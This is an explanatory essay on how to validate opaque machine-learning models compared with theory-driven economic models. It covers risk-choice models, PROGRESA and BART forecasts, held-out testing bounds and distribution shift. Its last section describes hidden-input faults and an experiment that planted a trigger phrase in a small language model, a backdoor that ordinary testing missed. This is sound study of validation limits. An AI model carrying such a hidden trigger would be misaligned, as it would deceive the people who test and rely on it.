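# Validating black-box models that predict better than theory-driven ones

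## Two kinds of model and the question of trust

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's rainfall or a patient's chance of a stroke. Researchers build these models in two broad ways. They can write equations that describe how the subject works and use data only to set the few numbers the theory doesn't specify. Or they can start with a very flexible formula and have a computer adjust it until its output matches past cases. The flexible formulas often predict better, but in many cases nobody can follow how they produce a prediction. Scientists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about how far to rely on them and what evidence would settle the question.

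### One task done two ways

In a standard laboratory task for studying risk, economists show a subject a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and ask what guaranteed sum the subject would accept in its place. That sum is the lottery's certainty equivalent. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) compares the two approaches on the problem of predicting the certainty equivalent from the prizes and their odds.

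On expected utility theory, a classic account of such choices, people weigh the worth of each prize by its probability. In the simple version Liang gives, a prize of z dollars is worth z^α, so a lottery paying z₁ with probability p₁ and z₂ with probability p₂ has the certainty equivalent

(p₁z₁^α + p₂z₂^α)^(1/α).

Only α comes from the data. The $100 lottery is worth its average payout, $50, to the person if α is 1, but only $25 if α is 0.5. α therefore measures the person's dislike of risk, which is stronger the further α falls below 1.

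Prospect theory adds the idea that people misjudge probabilities. The version that Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested has four parameters. Two describe how the worth of money flattens out for gains and for losses. The other two, γ and δ, bend the probabilities, so that a chance p counts as

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

When γ is 0.5 and δ is 1, a person treats a 10% chance as 25% and a 90% chance as 75%. They would overpay for long shots and undervalue near-certainties.

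A random forest contains none of this and needs no assumptions about risk. It is built from decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the larger prize above $40? is its probability below 0.3?) and predicts the average answer that past subjects gave to the lotteries in the same branch. At every step the computer picks the question that most reduces the squared error. It grows many trees, each on a different random resample of the data, and averages their predictions. Andrews and colleagues had an average of about 2,750 answers from each of 44 groups of subjects. Within 38 groups, the forest predicted slightly better than either theory.

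Expected utility and prospect theory are *theory-driven models*. They use data, but their form comes from an account of how the subject works, so their parts and parameters stand for something. The parameter γ, for example, describes how people treat probabilities. The forest is a *learned model*, a flexible model whose form and many parameters come from fitting data to reduce prediction error. A single split in one of its trees, such as one at $40, stands for very little.

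### A range with hybrids in the middle

A theory also rules out some behavior. No value of α will fit a person who overweights small chances, whereas a forest with enough data could fit that person and almost any other. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) measure how much a method rules out. They generated artificial subjects whose answers were random but stayed within the range of the prizes and never fell when the lottery improved. They then fitted each method to a sample of the answers and divided its remaining error by the error from predicting the average payout. A result of zero means that the method can fit any such subject.

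With samples of 100 lotteries, a three-parameter version of prospect theory scored 0.123 for restrictiveness, where a higher score means a more restrictive model. Fixing one of the parameters raised the score to 0.584. Two ready-made neural networks for predicting from tables scored about 0.015. (A neural network is a formula built from many layers of weighted sums, with the weights set by training.) The full theory's score was therefore closer to the networks' scores than to that of its own two-parameter version. Prediction programs that the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote without running any code scored 0.328, so they were more restrictive than the full theory. In 92% of the fits, the program used the type of formula that the economists use.

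Some researchers deliberately build hybrids. Liang describes work by Peterson and colleagues (2021), who kept prospect theory's rule for combining worth and probability but let a neural network learn the shape of both curves. Plonsky and colleagues (2017) instead kept the flexible algorithm and gave it quantities that theorists thought mattered. Adding simple comparisons between two lotteries, such as the difference in average payout, cut the squared error by more than 70%. Adding 13 further quantities from earlier research, including regret, cut the remaining error by 37%. In principle the algorithm could have derived all of these quantities from the prizes and odds, but with limited data it did not.

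### Black boxes, ground truth and validation

A *black box* is a model whose inputs and outputs anyone can see, but people cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The owner of a neural network can print out every weight, but according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the mathematical expression of a trained network generally cannot be interpreted in terms of the subject being studied, so a person cannot work out how its parts combine to give the output. Andrews and colleagues instead apply the term to any flexible method without explicit economic structure.

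Some learned models are not black boxes in the stricter sense. An *interpretable model* is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches each prediction. In the late 1970s the statistician Leo Breiman studied delays in criminal trials and showed a group of Colorado judges one such model, a large decision tree grown from court records. One split separated off a district with longer delays. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in that district were dragging their feet. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) has in mind models small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. A forest of a hundred trees is not interpretable in this sense, although each tree is readable on its own.

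Theory-driven models can be hard to follow too. *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, gives the example of researchers who simulate the climate or a newborn star. They know the equations, but they still run the simulation many times under different conditions and look for patterns in the results, much as they might probe a black box.

*Ground truth* is the outcome used to score a prediction. Despite the name, it can be inaccurate, because people can measure the outcome badly. In the lottery task, it is the sum the subject reported. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out that different subjects report different sums for the same lottery, so even the best model that gives one answer per lottery will have some error.

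*Validation* means gathering evidence that a model is good enough for a stated use. A forest that predicts next month's students in the same laboratory may be no good for pricing insurance. The basic tool is the *held-out test*, in which the modeller sets some cases aside before fitting and scores the finished model on them. Flexible models especially need this test because they can overfit, which means they match the quirks of the data they were fitted to and then do badly on new data. In one consulting project, Breiman set out to detect chlorine in a chemical compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into. He had 30,000 compounds of known structure, built a decision tree using 25,000 of them, and tested it on the other 5,000. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

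### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001) drew on projects like that one in *Statistical Modeling*, a paper that still frames the debate. He described nature as a box, with input variables going in one side and responses coming out the other, and divided statisticians by how they treat what is inside.

People in the "data modeling culture" assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation plus random noise, then estimate its parameters and check whether the result is compatible with the data. People in the "algorithmic modeling culture" treat the inside as complex and unknown. They look for any function that predicts the responses and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. In 2001, Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one, though the balance has surely shifted since.

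Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted equation describe the equation, and apply to nature only if the equation resembles nature. He thought the usual checks were too weak to show that it did, particularly since many different equations may fit the same data about equally well. He still valued understanding, but his advice was "to go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." Rudin, rereading him after 25 years, thinks his division of models into two kinds left no room for learned models that are also simple.

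### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, classified modelling by its purpose, whereas Breiman had classified modellers by their methods. She uses "explaining" to mean testing a causal hypothesis and "predicting" to mean estimating new observations from their inputs. The two differ because theories concern things like trust or poverty, which researchers can measure only indirectly. An explanatory modeller wants an equation that faithfully represents the theory, while a predictive modeller uses the equation as a tool, whether or not it corresponds to any cause.

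She makes the point exact with a standard breakdown of expected squared error on a new case:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + estimation variance.

Var(Y) is the scatter in the outcome that no model with these inputs could remove. Bias is the error from having the wrong form of model. Estimation variance arises because parameter values estimated from a sample vary from one sample to another. Explanatory modelling aims to keep bias low, while predictive modelling aims to keep the sum of bias and estimation variance low. If a cause is real but weak and the data are few, leaving it out makes the model wrong and adds some bias, but the total error can fall because there is one fewer uncertain parameter to estimate. Shmueli shows that a "wrong" model can predict better than the correct one in this way.

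A better score therefore does not by itself make a model the truer account. This gives theorists only limited reassurance, because good explanatory fit does not imply good prediction either, and in some fields hardly anyone had checked. Shmueli cites a search she and Koppius made of 1,072 articles published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. Of the 52 empirical papers they found that made predictive claims, only seven had done proper predictive modelling or testing.

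### Three things "understanding" can mean

The complaint that nobody understands a model may mean any of three things. It may mean that nobody understands the subject, such as why people turn down fair gambles. It may mean that nobody knows how the model computes, meaning which steps lead from a lottery to a sum. Or it may mean that nobody knows why the computation tracks the subject well enough to keep giving correct outputs.

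The philosopher Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to show that people can fully understand how a model computes without knowing whether it describes the real world. In Schelling's model, two types of coin sit on a checkerboard. Any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other type moves to the nearest free square, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated. The procedure is simple enough for a child to follow, but when Schelling introduced it there was no empirical evidence that real households move for such reasons, and the limited evidence that now exists came many years later. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty".

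She contrasts it with a neural network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Nobody can trace the network's calculations, but doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous, so the link is fairly strong. The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. Deep Patient did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which made the frequency of testing uninformative. If so, the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the course of disease.

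Sullivan concludes that weak links, more than opacity, keep people from understanding a subject through a learned model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, contests her comparison with Schelling's board and instead treats learned models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it. The link and the network's opacity are also harder to separate than the examples suggest, because finding out whether the mole classifier responds to the mole or to something else in the photograph reveals something about both the link and the network. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Boge's finer distinction between ignorance of how a network learns and ignorance of what it has learned.

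### Trusting a model and being justified in trusting it

A person trusts a model when they act on its output without checking it. Whether that trust is justified depends on their evidence. They may trust a model without good evidence that it is reliable, or not trust it despite having such evidence.

Breiman describes a well-known university statistician who studied whether the faculty's salaries showed sex discrimination. The statistician fitted a linear equation to the personnel files, with 25 variables for academic performance and one for gender, and the gender coefficient was statistically significant. Breiman writes that people took this "as gospel", although nobody had done much to check whether a linear equation could have produced such data. There may well have been discrimination, but readers wrongly treated their understanding of every coefficient as a reason to believe the result.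 The opposite mistake is just as possible, as when a doctor ignores a network with an excellent record on patients exactly like hers because she cannot see how it works.

Suppose a random forest that nobody can interpret predicts the same held-out cases better than a theory whose every parameter has a meaning. Its better score is a reason to use the forest for more cases of the same kind, but people mostly want predictions for a new town, a new hospital or next year. A good theory can help there because its parts can be used in new settings. The 4gravitons post gives the example of physicists using the particles and fields in the Standard Model, their theory of matter's basic constituents, to reason about stars and nuclear reactors. A forest fitted to lottery answers has no such parts. People disagree about whether that is a reason to trust it less when it keeps predicting better.

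There are three main answers to the question of when to trust a black-box model. Some hold that a good record under proper testing is enough to justify relying on a model, whatever goes on inside it. Others hold that trust needs understanding, because a record covers only the conditions in which the model was tested, and relying on it in other conditions requires some grasp of why it works. Rudin and others would replace the black box with an interpretable model, which they argue can often predict just as well.

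## How a theory-driven model is checked against ground truth

The parts of a theory-driven model stand for something, so people can check more than its final output against ground truth. They can also check whether its parameters are right, whether each assumption holds, and whether the model still predicts well after someone changes the conditions. Modellers have six main checks, given here roughly from least to most demanding. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin applied several of them to a model of how poor families in rural Mexico decide whether to send their children to school.

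### Recovering known parameters

Before fitting a theory-driven model to real data, a modeller can choose parameter values, simulate data from the model using those values, and run the fitting procedure on the simulated data. If the estimates aren't close to the chosen values, the modeller shouldn't rely on the procedure to estimate the parameters from real data.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, give a stripped-down version of their model that is small enough to work through by hand. A family with one child chooses between school and work. If the child works, the family gains a wage of w pesos. If the child goes to school, the family gains a benefit worth α pesos on average, which varies between families along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Families choose school when the benefit exceeds the wage, so the share choosing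 school is

P(school) = Φ((α − w)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the true values are α = 100 and σ = 50 pesos a week. The formula gives 84% attendance where the wage is 50 and 31% where it is 125. If a modeller simulates 1,000 families at each wage, chance will move the counts a little, perhaps to 850 and 300. Φ(z) is 0.85 when z is 1.036 and 0.30 when z is −0.524, so

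(α − 50)/σ = 1.036 and (α − 125)/σ = −0.524.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 75/σ = 1.560, so σ is about 48.1 and α about 99.8, both close to the true values. In this model, a subsidy of 25 pesos for attending school has the same effect as a 25-peso cut in the wage. At a wage of 125 pesos, the subsidy would raise attendance from 31% to 50% under the true values, and the fitted model predicts a rise from 30% to just under 50%.

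Now suppose that every family faces a wage of 50. About 85% attend, but this gives only one equation for two unknowns. The pair α = 100 and σ = 48 fits the data as well as the pair α = 150 and σ = 97, but with the 25-peso subsidy the first predicts 94% attendance and the second 90%. The modeller therefore learns, before any fieldwork, that the survey must include families who face different wages.

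Sometimes a larger survey of the same people would not provide the data a model needs. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a review of work that combines economic models with experiments, gives the example of people who qualify for welfare but refuse it because of the stigma. A modeller cannot estimate how strong that reluctance is from people who were never offered welfare.

Parameter recovery can reveal faulty code and uninformative data, but not a false theory, because the simulated families behave exactly according to the theory.

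### Comparing the fitted model with the data

After fitting a model to real data, the modeller can compare its output with those data. In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school or stays at home. From age 12, a child can work for pay instead. In the surveys, boys' attendance fell by 9.2 percentage points between ages 11 and 12, when many children finish primary school, compared with 11.8 points in the model. Todd and Wolpin tested the predicted shares against the actual shares for each age and sex, and found no statistically significant differences at the 5% level.

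The model understated school attendance in 19 of the 20 groups by age and sex. Each gap was small enough to be due to chance, but so many in the same direction suggest a slight bias. The model also overstated the wages of working children, by about 10% for boys and 28% for girls, although the girls' figure rests on only 49 observed wages. This error matters because the wage a child gives up is the main cost of schooling in the model.

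A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers usually try one form, see where it fits badly, and revise it. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that they chose the form of the families' preferences in their model partly this way. As their later review explains, this biases the usual tests toward passing the model, and several models with different structures may fit equally well. Breiman's complaint about rival equations therefore applies to carefully built theories as well as to standard regressions.

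### Comparing parameters with independent measurements

If a parameter describes something real, a researcher may be able to measure it in another way. For example, an economist who infers a person's dislike of risk from lottery choices could check whether the same value explains the insurance that person buys. If it doesn't, one of the measurements may be poor, or people may not have a single, stable attitude to risk.

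In the 1970s, American researchers ran experiments with a negative income tax, which guarantees poor people an income and reduces the payment as they earn more. Economists had already used ordinary data to estimate how much people change their working hours when the tax rate changes, and the experiments gave them a separate measurement. Todd and Wolpin cite a 1987 summary by Burtless, who found that the estimates from ordinary data were somewhat higher than those from the experiments. Economists didn't automatically trust the experimental estimates more, since the experiments had design problems of their own. A modeller who finds such a mismatch knows that something is wrong but may not know which number to correct.

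Ground truth can also depend on the researcher's choices. The Mexican surveys recorded enrollment only around the interview dates, so Todd and Wolpin had to decide what counted as a year of school. They counted a child as attending if the child was enrolled in at least one of the year's two surveys and had completed a grade, and they settled most of the awkward cases by hand. Their rules raised the measured attendance rate of 13-year-old girls from 67.5% to 70.9%. Weather forecasters also have to choose which record to score their forecasts against.

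Nobody can apply this check to the split points in a random forest, or to many of the parameters in theory-driven models. The Mexican model has dozens of parameters that describe preferences. One is the displeasure parents feel at sending a child to school behind the normal grade for their age, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure that independently.

### Testing assumptions and components separately

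A model's output can be right because two of its errors cancel. In the small schooling model, attendance depends on α − w, the gap between the benefit of school and the wage. If the modeller overstates both by 20 pesos, predicted attendance doesn't change. The errors wouldn't affect a forecast for a subsidy of a fixed amount, but they would distort a forecast for a 25% rise in wages. To find them, the modeller has to compare the model's wages, not just its attendance, with real data.

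Todd and Wolpin tested several assumptions in this way. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that parents send a child to school only if all younger siblings of the same sex attend, and that a child works for pay only if all older siblings do. About 5% of households broke the schooling rule and about 1% broke the work rule. They also used numerical approximations to calculate how families weigh the future, and making these much finer had little effect on the results.

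They also assumed that families outside the subsidy program didn't expect to join it later, since a family that expected money might keep a child in school in the meantime. Any such effect should have appeared in 1998 but not in 1997, before the program began. The model fitted both years about equally well, so they found no strong sign of it. When Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a different model of the same program, assuming that these families expected to join improved the fit to some schooling patterns and worsened it for others.

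Other assumptions are harder to isolate, such as the assumption that families can neither save nor borrow. Todd and Wolpin argue that this matters little because they estimate that an extra peso is worth nearly as much to a richer family as to a poorer one. However, that estimate comes from the model itself.

### Predicting held-out cases

Testing a model on held-out cases makes it harder for modellers to fool themselves by revising the model until it fits. If they choose those cases at random, the test estimates the model's error on other cases of the same kind.

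Even so, economists disagree about how much data to hold back, because every family left out of the fitting makes the estimates less precise. In *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, Schorfheide and Wolpin grant that holding back data is intuitively appealing but find it poorly grounded in statistical theory. They imagine a policymaker who hires two modellers and rewards them for good fit. If the modellers have all the data, each has an incentive to adjust the model after seeing the answers and overstate how well it fits. Todd and Wolpin report that, in the paper's numerical example, the policymaker did best by holding back half of the sample.

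Held-out cases can also be too easy to predict. Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of career choice to American men aged 16 to 26, then used it to forecast occupations between ages 27 and 44. It predicted white-collar employment better than a purely statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. Todd and Wolpin point out that such data contain strong age trends that the models build in, so quite different models might do similarly well. The test did rule out a version in which the men ignored the future, because its forecasts were implausible.

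### Predicting an intervention

Families held out at random face the same prices and rules as the families used to fit the model, so the model can predict their choices by capturing regularities that hold only under those rules. Predicting what people will do after the rules change is harder, and it is the kind of prediction for which policymakers most need a theory.

One early test used a company pension plan that encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the company offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted their models to data from before the offer and forecast how many workers would retire. According to Todd and Wolpin, a model in which workers weigh the value of retiring now against retiring later predicted better than a standard statistical model that left out this comparison.

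### McFadden's forecast for BART

In 1971 the economist Daniel McFadden was looking for a severe test of a new way to predict travel. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which divided a city into zones and assumed that traffic between two zones rises with their populations or jobs and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) explains in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that these models were little help in predicting the use of a new kind of transport. They also discarded details about individual travellers, such as whether a car was available for the trip.

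McFadden modelled each person's choice instead. He gave every way of travelling a score V, based on features such as its cost, its waiting time and the walk to the stop. In the multinomial logit model that he used, the chance that a person chooses option i is

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(Vₙ)).

The weights on cost and time come from trips people already make. To add a railway that doesn't yet exist, the modeller calculates its score from the planned fares, times and stations and includes it in the sum. This works only if people judge the new option by the same features as the old ones.

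The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was then under construction around San Francisco. McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. Officials forecast in 1973 that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

| Way of travelling to work | McFadden's forecast | Outcome in 1975 | Error in percentage points |
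|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

The forecast for BART was much more accurate than the forecasts for driving alone and for the bus. McFadden wrote that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons." They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They could see this only by looking at the separate parts of the forecast.

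The official figure was also a weak benchmark. McFadden describes it as based very loosely on gravity model calculations, with some boosterism added, so beating it does not show that his method would have beaten a careful gravity model. But he made his forecast before BART opened, when there were no BART trips to fit the model to, so the result is stronger evidence than any fit to existing journeys.

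### Todd and Wolpin's forecast for PROGRESA

PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997, paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Monthly payments started at 70 pesos in third grade and rose to 255 pesos for girls and 225 for boys in ninth grade. To measure the program's effect, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to serve as controls. Households in the program villages began receiving money in the autumn of 1998.

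Todd and Wolpin wanted to predict the effect without using data from any family that had received the subsidy, so they fitted their model to families in the control villages and to those in the program villages before the payments began. Public schooling was already free, so they couldn't see how attendance changed with its price. They used children's wages instead, as in the small model above. Where a child could earn more, the family gave up more income by sending the child to school, so a subsidy should have the same effect as a lower wage. They also had to assume that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of the child's earnings.

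They then added the payments to each family's budget, calculated what the families would choose, and compared these predictions with what happened. The experiment yields more than one estimate of the effect, because a researcher can compare program villages with control villages, compare program villages before and after the payments, or combine the two. The predicted effect also varies a little with the group of families used to calculate it.

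| Children aged 12 to 15 | Attendance with subsidy, predicted | Attendance with subsidy, actual | Rise in percentage points, predicted | Rise in percentage points, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |

The model predicted attendance under the subsidy to within a percentage point for both sexes. But a policymaker wants to know how much the subsidy adds, and the model predicted this well for girls and badly for boys. It predicted similar effects for both, while the measured effect on boys was roughly half the effect on girls. In the control villages, which had no subsidy, the model predicted boys' attendance of 68.8% in 1998, when it was 72.5%. The close match for boys in the subsidized villages therefore probably came in part from adding too large an effect to too low a starting point.

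The model's error for boys may be weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families, which left 262 boys of this age in the subsidized group. When researchers included families with land, the measured effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls. The model did worst on children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but fallen behind. It overstated their attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experiment measured the effect on these small groups imprecisely.

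The experiment had tested only one schedule of payments, but because the model had predicted that subsidy's effects fairly well, Todd and Wolpin could use it to compare programs nobody had tried. Nearly all children attended the early grades anyway, so the economists simulated dropping the payments before sixth grade and raising the rest by 43%. At about the same cost as the original program, girls would complete an average of 6.97 years of school, compared with 6.83 under the original and 6.29 with no program. An unconditional income of 5,000 pesos a year would achieve only about 20% of the original program's gain at roughly nine times the cost.

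Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago also found a large benefit from moving money to the higher grades, even though their model treats each child separately and leaves out decisions about births. The agreement between two such different models makes the advice more credible, but it also means we can't use this finding to determine which account of family life is right.

Attanasio and his colleagues included the subsidized families when fitting their model. This let them relax the assumption that a peso of subsidy has the same effect as a peso of wages, but they could no longer test the model against those families. Galiani and Pantano recommend reserving some experimental variation for fitting and some for testing whenever possible.

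### When plausible estimates miss an experiment

Researchers can rarely run an experiment for every program, so they often estimate the effect by comparing people who joined with people who didn't. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested how well this works. The National Supported Work Demonstration had randomly assigned disadvantaged, unemployed people in American cities to receive job training or not. Comparing the two groups' later earnings gave a trustworthy measure of the training's effect.

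LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the randomly assigned control group with people from two national surveys. He then applied several standard methods that economists used to correct for differences between such groups. Some adjusted for recorded characteristics, some compared changes in earnings over time, and some modelled who enters training. Each method relies on a reasonable-sounding assumption about what the trainees would have earned without the program. But the methods gave different estimates, many of them far from the experimental result. Todd and Wolpin wrote in their review that the range was too wide to be useful.

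These methods estimate the effect of an existing program and don't describe how people decide, so their failure doesn't directly show that models like McFadden's are wrong. But models of behavior also depend on assumptions about differences between people that researchers can't observe. Without the experiment, readers would have had little reason to doubt any one of these estimates.

Economists then looked for ways to spot a bad estimate without an experiment. Heckman and Hotz applied the methods to earnings from before the training, when its effect had to be zero, so any other estimate revealed a bias. This test ruled out some methods, but the estimates from the rest still differed substantially. Dehejia and Wahba later got close to the experimental result by matching each trainee with similar people in the surveys. Smith and Todd reanalysed the data and found that this success depended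 heavily on which trainees the researchers included.

Part of the problem was the data. In another training experiment, Heckman, Ichimura and Todd found that matching worked well only when the data on trainees and the comparison group came from the same sources, both groups lived in the same local labor markets, and researchers had detailed information on what led people to join. A sensible formula is of limited use if the survey doesn't record why some people sought training and others did not.

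### Why success never proves a model true

A model might pass all six checks and still be wrong. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues on logical and practical grounds that scientists can confirm a model of a natural system but can never verify it, in the sense of establishing that it is true.

Correct predictions can add support for a model, but they can't prove it true. Suppose a groundwater model implies that the level in a well will fall by a metre, and it does. Concluding that the model is true would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a different model, perhaps one nobody has considered, might imply the same fall.

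In practice, natural systems are open. Rain, pumping and seepage from outside the mapped area all affect a well, and geologists see the rock only where someone has drilled. Because they never have complete access to the system, a model that has matched every measurement may still fail when something the model leaves out changes. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that scientists can judge models only relative to one another, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

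Economies are also open systems. The PROGRESA forecast assumed that children's wages would stay fixed, but a national program that drew many children out of work could push up wages for those who kept working. Todd and Wolpin simulated the subsidy with a 25% rise in children's wages, and the predicted gain in schooling fell to 85% of the original forecast for girls and 69% for boys. They had no estimate of how much wages would actually rise.

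Rykiel (1996) found much the same dispute among ecologists, some of whom considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. Much depends on what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues rule out proving that a model is true, but not gathering evidence that it is good enough for a particular use. McFadden's model was good enough to forecast how many commuters would take BART, but it would have misled a planner deciding how many feeder buses the stations needed, because it overstated how far people were willing to walk.

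## What a held-out test shows about a model nobody understands

A held-out test needs only a model's predictions and the true outcomes, so a modeller can run it without knowing how the model works. That makes it the natural way to validate a black box. It also provides a strong mathematical guarantee, but only under certain conditions.

### The guarantee

Suppose a model predicts whether each patient leaving a hospital will be back within a month. A tester scores each prediction 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average score on n test patients is the measured accuracy, p̂. The tester wants to know the true accuracy, p, the share of predictions the model would get right across all the patients it will be used on. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far apart p̂ and p are likely to be. The reasoning takes four steps.

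1. A single score lies between 0 and 1 and averages p. Those two facts are enough to show that, for any positive number s, the average value of e^(s(score − p)) is at most e^(s²/8).
2. If the cases are independent, these averages multiply. For the sum of all n differences between score and p, the corresponding average is at most e^(ns²/8).
3. A quantity that is never negative can't reach a given level more often than its average divided by that level. If p̂ exceeds p by ε or more, the differences add up to at least nε and the exponential reaches e^(snε). The chance of this is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε).
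4. Setting s to 4ε makes this limit as small as possible, at e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to p̂ falling short of p by ε or more, so adding the two gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

If the tester accepts a risk δ of being wrong, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test cases and a 5% risk, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. With the 5,000 compounds that Breiman set aside to test his chlorine detector, it is about 1.9 points, so his 95% score was not due to chance.

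The four steps don't require any knowledge of the model's inner workings, so they work equally well for a decision tree, a neural network with billions of weights or a doctor's guesses. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the result of a held-out test as a contract about the model's overall performance on future data from the same source.

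### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers average performance, and the margin is much wider for small groups, at about 13.6 points for a subgroup of 100 cases. One of the models that D'Amour and colleagues examined classifies skin conditions from photographs. Its test set had about 4,000 images, which gives a margin of roughly 2 points overall. Only 109 of those images showed one of the darker skin types, so the margin for that type is 13 points.

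The modeller also has to choose the model before seeing the test results. Someone who tests k models on the same cases and reports the best must replace δ with δ/k in the formula. For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, this widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times to sort small photographs into ten classes. He changed only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%. When Jordan split the test photographs into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, which showed that the apparently better networks had been lucky with particular photographs.

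The test cases must also be independent. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less evidence of a model's accuracy than one X-ray from each of ten patients. Leakage, in which a model receives information it would not have in real use, can inflate the score no matter how large the test is.

The most important requirement is that the test cases come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Researchers call a difference between those conditions and the ones in training and testing *distribution shift*. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on familiar cases, but 20% of the cases in use are of a kind missing from the test. Its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 76%, if it gets all the unfamiliar cases wrong, to 96%, if it gets them all right. Testing it on additional familiar cases would not narrow that range.

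### Two models that agree on every test case

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) formalize this gap in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Their *separation theorem* covers every measure that a tester can calculate from the test inputs, the true answers and the model's outputs, including accuracy and calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen). It states that two models can be identical on all of these measures and still differ in accuracy by any chosen margin below 50 percentage points once conditions change.

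The proof adds an input that is always zero in testing. For example, two models might detect a disease from X-rays and also receive a number that is 1 if the image came from a portable scanner and 0 otherwise. Model A ignores this number. Model B is the same except that it adds a large amount to its disease score whenever the number is 1. The test hospital has no portable scanners, so the number is always 0, and both models give the same output for every patient and score 95%.

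Then a second hospital adopts the models and uses a portable scanner for 20% of its patients. Model B diagnoses the disease in all of them, but only a quarter have it, so it is right 25% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%.

Model A, which doesn't depend on the scanner, stays at 95%. The hospital could not have learned which model to buy from any statistical analysis of the original test. When Shakhovska and colleagues built such a pair of models on artificial data, the two gave identical predictions in testing, but in the changed conditions one was right 82% of the time and the other 41%. They also proved that the input doesn't have to be exactly zero in testing. If it varies only slightly, the models' test results differ only slightly, but their performance in use can still differ greatly.

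The theorem proves that a model can contain such an input, but Shakhovska and colleagues, who call their construction an "existence witness," don't claim that models in use typically do. The theorem also assumes that the tester only observes cases as they come. A tester who can choose the inputs could take 50 ordinary X-rays, change the scanner number from 0 to 1, and run both models again. Model B would classify every image as diseased, and the tester would find the fault without examining the model's internals or knowing the right diagnoses.

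Shakhovska and colleagues go further, arguing that detecting this kind of fault requires access to the model's structure, so a buyer who can only send inputs to a vendor's system cannot certify it against such faults before use. That follows only if the buyer just tests cases like those in the original test. Flipping one labelled input is easy, but searching all the phrases or pixel patterns that might trigger a hidden fault is much harder, and looking inside the model may not help. In one of their own experiments, they trained a small language model to misclassify any message containing a rare phrase. Ordinary test results barely changed, and neither did their analysis of which words drove the model's decisions, because they ran it on messages without the phrase.

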